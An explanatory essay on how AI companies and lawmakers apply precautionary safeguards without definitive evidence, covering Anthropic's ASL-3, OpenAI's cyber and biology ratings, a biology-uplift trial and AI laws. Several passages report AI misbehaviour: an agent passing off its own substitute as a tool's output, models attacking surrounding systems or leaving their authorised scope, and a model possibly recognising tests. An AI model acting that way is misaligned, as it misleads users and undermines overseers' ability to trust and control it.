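AI companies have already taken precautions against dangers that they hadn't shown to be real. Anthropic and OpenAI both tie their safeguards to capability thresholds, which describe abilities an AI model would need before it posed a new danger, such as being able to help an amateur make a biological weapon. Tests for these abilities are imperfect, so a company often has to decide what to do without knowing whether a new model has crossed a threshold.

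### Safeguards without definitive evidence

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for stricter protections, known as AI Safety Level 3 or ASL-3, if a model could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it hadn't determined whether the model could do this. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company applied the standard as "a precautionary measure" because it "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard".

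Anthropic had positive grounds for concern, even though "could not rule out", taken literally, describes a mere possibility. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on tasks that stand in for parts of weapons work, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tested before. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4 improved less and came nowhere near the threshold. Anthropic also ruled out that Claude Opus 4 needed the still stricter ASL-4. It could therefore use its tests to distinguish between models and between levels of danger, which it could not have done by appealing to a mere possibility.

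As Anthropic describes the policy, a model needed the higher level of protection if it had reached the threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. Anthropic therefore had to treat a new model as dangerous until tests cleared it. Under this rule, the company had little choice once its tests were inconclusive, although the phrase "precautionary measure" makes the decision sound voluntary.

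The protections imposed a fairly light burden. Filters checked users' requests and the model's answers, and blocked a narrow range of help with weapons, initially only biological weapons. More than 100 security measures made it harder to steal the model. The filters sometimes blocked harmless requests, but vetted organisations could get exemptions. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if it later found that the model hadn't crossed the threshold.

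OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI's policy has two thresholds, High and Critical, and a model is High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that "we do not have definitive evidence" of this ability, but that it had "chosen to take a precautionary approach" and apply the High safeguards. An OpenAI employee quoted in Fortune (2025) thought that releasing the model without them would have been "deeply irresponsible".

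The evidence was mixed. On ten very hard biology questions that required searching the scientific literature, the agent got four right, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. On several other tests it did no better than o3. When it couldn't get a protein-design tool to work, it wrote its own substitute and presented the results as the tool's. Experts who tried the system thought inexperienced users would still need practical laboratory skills, and its mistakes could set back even users with some experience by months.

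OpenAI gave a good reason for caution despite these failures. Its previous models had already been close to the threshold, and a company that only asked whether each model was much more dangerous than the last could pass any threshold through a series of small improvements without noticing. *Risky Business*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, praised the decision as an example for other developers. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same rating the following month, in almost the same words.

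The third case concerned hacking, where a model is rated High if it removes the obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI studied severe past attacks and found that each had required three skills: discovering useful security flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. It chose a test for each skill. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the coding model, released in February 2026, was the first to pass all three tests. OpenAI treated it as High because, in its words, "we cannot rule out the possibility" that it had reached the threshold.

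A model had to pass all the tests to be rated High, but passing was not enough, because the tests left out much that makes real attacks difficult, such as defenders who notice an intruder. OpenAI could rule out a High rating for its earlier models because each had failed at least one test. GPT-5.3-Codex had passed them all, so OpenAI could not rule out a High rating for it on the same grounds.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful when he announced the model. Fortune (2026) quotes a post in which he called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits ‘high’ for cybersecurity". If later evidence showed that the model had never been that dangerous, Altman's claim would be false, but the system card's would still be true.

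### Astra: from doubt to a finding

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that early tests of a coming model, Astra, had raised the same doubt about the higher threshold, Critical. The company wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and had monitors check what the model did whenever it acted as an agent.

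OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, still described the evidence as preliminary. By 1 September the evidence was much stronger. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them to run commands on the underlying computer. It had also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, its first model to get that rating. If the company had waited for this conclusion before acting, it would have worked on a model with these abilities for more than three weeks under weaker controls.

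It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own rule. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company should halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The framework didn't specify them, because OpenAI expected to update it before any model became that capable. But on 18 August 2026, when Astra was already under suspicion, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the framework.

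In the meantime, OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks after the July attack on Hugging Face, in which Astra had played no part. It delayed a larger training run until 28 August and continued smaller work under stricter controls. OpenAI had arguably specified adequate safeguards by the time it resumed, but outsiders can't easily check this when the company is revising the standard while applying it.

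OpenAI planned to release Astra despite its Critical rating. It decided to limit the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first, and trained the model to refuse harmful requests. When testers tried to trick Astra into helping with attacks, it refused 91.5 per cent of their requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI had further filters and monitoring for the requests Astra didn't refuse.

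In November OpenAI went further and released a model rated Critical, built to find and exploit security flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that only a small group of vetted customers got access at first. OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser, which its developer, Mozilla, had begun to fix. Withholding the model from everyone would have protected people from its misuse but also denied defenders its help.

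In late September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The company was responding to misbehaviour it had observed, not to a capability it couldn't rule out.

### How the companies' rules differ from Jonas's

When the companies had good grounds to suspect a danger, they applied the safeguards they would have used if it were certain, without giving a probability. In this respect their decisions resemble Jonas's rule, but they don't show that the companies think probabilities are unnecessary. Someone who used expected value would do the same if the safeguards had few drawbacks and the possible harm was large.

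Suppose a company's filters cost $100 million a year and would prevent half of all misuse disasters, each of which would do $100 billion of damage. The filters are worth their cost if the yearly chance of such a disaster is above one in 500. Suppose also that halting the company's work would prevent all of these disasters but cost $50 billion a year. A halt would be worth its cost only if the chance was above one in two. So a suspicion of danger that easily justifies filters may be far too weak to justify a halt, unless a halt would also prevent something much worse.

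OpenAI's framework has the same feature, because weaker grounds are enough for cheaper steps:

| What OpenAI believes about a model | What the 2025 framework requires |
|---|---|
| It has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't cover | Test it |
| It seems likely to cross a threshold | Start work on safeguards |
| It has reached High | Don't release it until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |
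| It has reached Critical | Apply safeguards during development too, and halt until the company has specified them |

The harms are also much smaller than the one that concerned Jonas. OpenAI's 2025 policy counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The first version, the *Preparedness Framework* of December 2023, explicitly included existential risk. The 2025 definition still covers extinction, but a disaster can count as severe while leaving nearly everyone alive. Humanity could recover from most such disasters, so it makes sense to weigh them against a model's benefits, which Jonas refused to do when humanity itself was at stake.

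To decide which dangers to track most closely, OpenAI asks whether there is a causal pathway to severe harm, which is close to asking for a mechanism. The harm must also be one that nobody could have caused in the same way with older tools, a condition much like Hansson's test of alternative causes. Unlike Jonas, OpenAI also requires that the company be able to measure the relevant ability.

That condition affects the dangers most closely tied to human extinction. In 2025, OpenAI set thresholds for biology and chemistry, for cybersecurity, and for AI that improves itself, partly because rapid self-improvement could threaten human control. It set none for a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, or to undermine its own safeguards, and left these for further research because its account of how they could lead to severe harm wasn't developed enough.

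A follower of Jonas would object that how easily we can measure a danger has nothing to do with how much we could lose. OpenAI could reply that if nobody can measure whether a model has reached a threshold, the company can always claim that it hasn't. This is a fair point about thresholds, but a company can also take precautions in response to how its models behave. After the agents' misconduct in July 2026, OpenAI added controls without first measuring how close its models were to escaping.

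### A test of the biological warning

Researchers have since tested one of the fears behind the 2025 decisions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked alone on tasks that modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use the internet and the leading AI models, and the rest only the internet.

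The trial bears directly on the companies' decisions. The AI group could use Claude Opus 4 from the start and GPT-5 from 7 August, and the researchers had access to versions without the companies' safety filters. The results therefore reflect what the models could contribute without those filters.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). When the researchers planned the trial, they assumed rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without it. A separate group of experts and skilled forecasters predicted 27 and 12 per cent. Both groups expected AI to more than double the success rate, but there was no sign that it did.

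But nine successes are too few to settle the question. If AI made no difference, about half of the successful participants should come from the AI group, and the chance of exactly four of the nine doing so would be roughly 25 per cent. If AI doubled the odds of success, about two thirds should come from that group, and the chance of exactly four would be about 10 per cent. The result is around two and a half times as likely if AI made no difference. Someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now put the chance of a doubling at a little under 30 per cent.

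Other results suggest that AI gave a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. At 21 of the 22 intermediate stages tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the stage. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered participants, to 2.62. They added this analysis after the main results proved uninformative, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

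Participants' own experience suggests that AI gave limited help. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Over the eight weeks, the people using AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it increasingly believed it would have helped.

The trial is a reason to doubt that the AI models of mid-2025 could turn beginners into competent virologists. But the companies had to decide whether to add safeguards before anyone had this evidence, so the trial doesn't show that they were wrong to add them.

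The trial also left out much of the danger. It excluded graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience, the people whom experts who tried ChatGPT agent expected it to help most. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Those steps might be harder than the tasks they were given, and AI might help with them more or less than it did with those tasks. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable for estimating the worst that advanced models could do.

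Anthropic could have cited the trial as a reason to remove the protections from Claude Opus 4, but its threshold referred only to "significantly" helping, and nobody had specified whether a 1.4-fold improvement would count. The companies had also moved on to newer models by the time the results appeared in February 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex that month and still treated it as High in biology. If a careful trial takes half a year or more and companies release new models every few months, the evidence will always be about older models, and a precaution meant to be temporary can last indefinitely. This is acceptable for a filter that occasionally inconveniences a biology student, but it would be a serious problem for a halt to all development.

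### What the law counts as a risk

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines risk in the standard way, as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, but regulators don't have to calculate a probability before the Act applies. The Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model belongs in this category if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. This amount of computing serves as a rough sign of the model's capability. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, but has to provide the evidence.

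California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will contribute to one of several kinds of disaster. These include an attack with a biological weapon the model helped create, and an incident in which the model evades its developer's control.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December on condition of amendments that brought it closer to California's law, which contains no such ban.

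| Law | How likely must the harm be? | How large must it be? | What must the developer do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | No minimum | Serious effects on health, safety, rights or society that can spread widely | Assess and reduce the risk, and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | "Foreseeable and material" | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from one incident | Publish and follow a safety plan if it is a large developer, and report serious incidents |
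| New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it | "Unreasonable" | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage | Keep the model off the market |

California's phrase combines possibility and probability, which people in this debate usually treat as alternatives. A risk is foreseeable if a sensible person could see how the harm might come about, which is close to a serious possibility. A risk is material if it is large enough to matter, so a court could consider how likely the harm is. But the law sets no minimum probability, and the judges in the Pfizer case didn't require one either.

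OpenAI treats the European and Californian definitions as compatible. OpenAI (2026) presents its *Frontier Governance Framework* as an explanation of how its practices fit both California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework uses the European term "systemic risk" and defines it to include "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm". A company can therefore meet both sets of rules with one procedure, even though only one of them defines risk through probability.

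Both laws can be vague about probability because they mainly require developers to investigate, manage and report on dangers. These duties are useful even if the danger turns out to be small. New York's original ban would have needed a more precise standard, because developers, regulators and courts would have had to agree on what counted as an unreasonable risk to know whether a model could be released.

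### Who has to prove what?

A rule's effect depends heavily on what it requires when neither safety nor danger can be proven. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, puts the whole burden of proof on those who want to build superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on development until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Its signatories include Hinton and Bengio.

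The statement's proposed ban on superintelligence is closer to Jonas's view than any company's policy is, because it calls for abstaining and doesn't require anyone to estimate a probability. Jonas could have accepted lifting the ban once scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, since the danger would then no longer be well-grounded. He would not have accepted public support as a substitute, because he thought that even unanimous consent couldn't justify gambling with humanity. The statement would require both scientific agreement and public support, so it doesn't conflict with him on this point.

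Critics can object that the ban might become permanent, because scientists may never reach such a consensus about a system they aren't allowed to build. Scientists could still study weaker systems and learn how well people can supervise AI that outperforms them at particular tasks, but some doubt about going further would always remain. A ban would also need a definition of superintelligence that inspectors could apply before anyone had built it. The statement removes the need to agree on p(doom), but inspectors would face the same problem as the companies in deciding when a system is close to a capability threshold.

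In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases, which put the burden of proof on developers in a less drastic way. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The operator of a nuclear plant, for example, may have to explain to a regulator why its reactor is safe. If the explanation fails, the reactor stays off, even if nobody has shown that it would cause an accident.

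OpenAI's 2025 framework already required something similar within the company. Before releasing a model that had crossed a threshold, staff had to list the ways it could cause severe harm, show how well the safeguards worked against each one, and assess the remaining risk. They could argue that the model lacked the ability to cause the harm, that it reliably followed instructions, or that monitors would stop it in time.

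OpenAI's tests of Astra are an example of such evidence. OpenAI gave its models some of the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the attack on Hugging Face, along with tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did. This supports the claim that Astra stays within its limits, but the support is weaker than it appears because Astra may have recognised the tests. OpenAI therefore also relies on monitoring, which could still protect people if Astra misbehaved.

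It also matters who judges the argument. At OpenAI, an internal group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders can reject it, and a board committee oversees them. This raises the same concern as when CERN chose its own physicists to assess its collider. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) that will independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Two days later, *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's protections for each stage, from isolated environments during research to safeguards against misuse after release. Outside assessors can expose a weak argument, but they change the burden of proof only if the company has to satisfy them before it goes ahead.

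A company can also change its own rules. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* (2025) points out that in 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It then released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without a public definition of ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. A company may have good reasons to revise an early policy, but a promise gives the public little protection if the company can withdraw it when it becomes inconvenient.

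Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its 2025 policy had committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level, and to stop if it couldn't show that they did. Semafor reported that the revised policy dropped this pledge and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company still publishes reports on its models' risks, but failing to show that a model is safe no longer automatically stops development.

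The argument for this change is that if one careful company pauses, it may only let less careful ones take the lead. OpenAI has a narrower exception that lets it relax a safeguard if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival.

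The argument may be correct in a particular case, but every leading company can make it about the others. All of them could then continue with models that none can show to be safe, even if each would prefer that everyone stopped. A law that applied to all of them would remove this excuse within the country that passed it, but not for competitors abroad.
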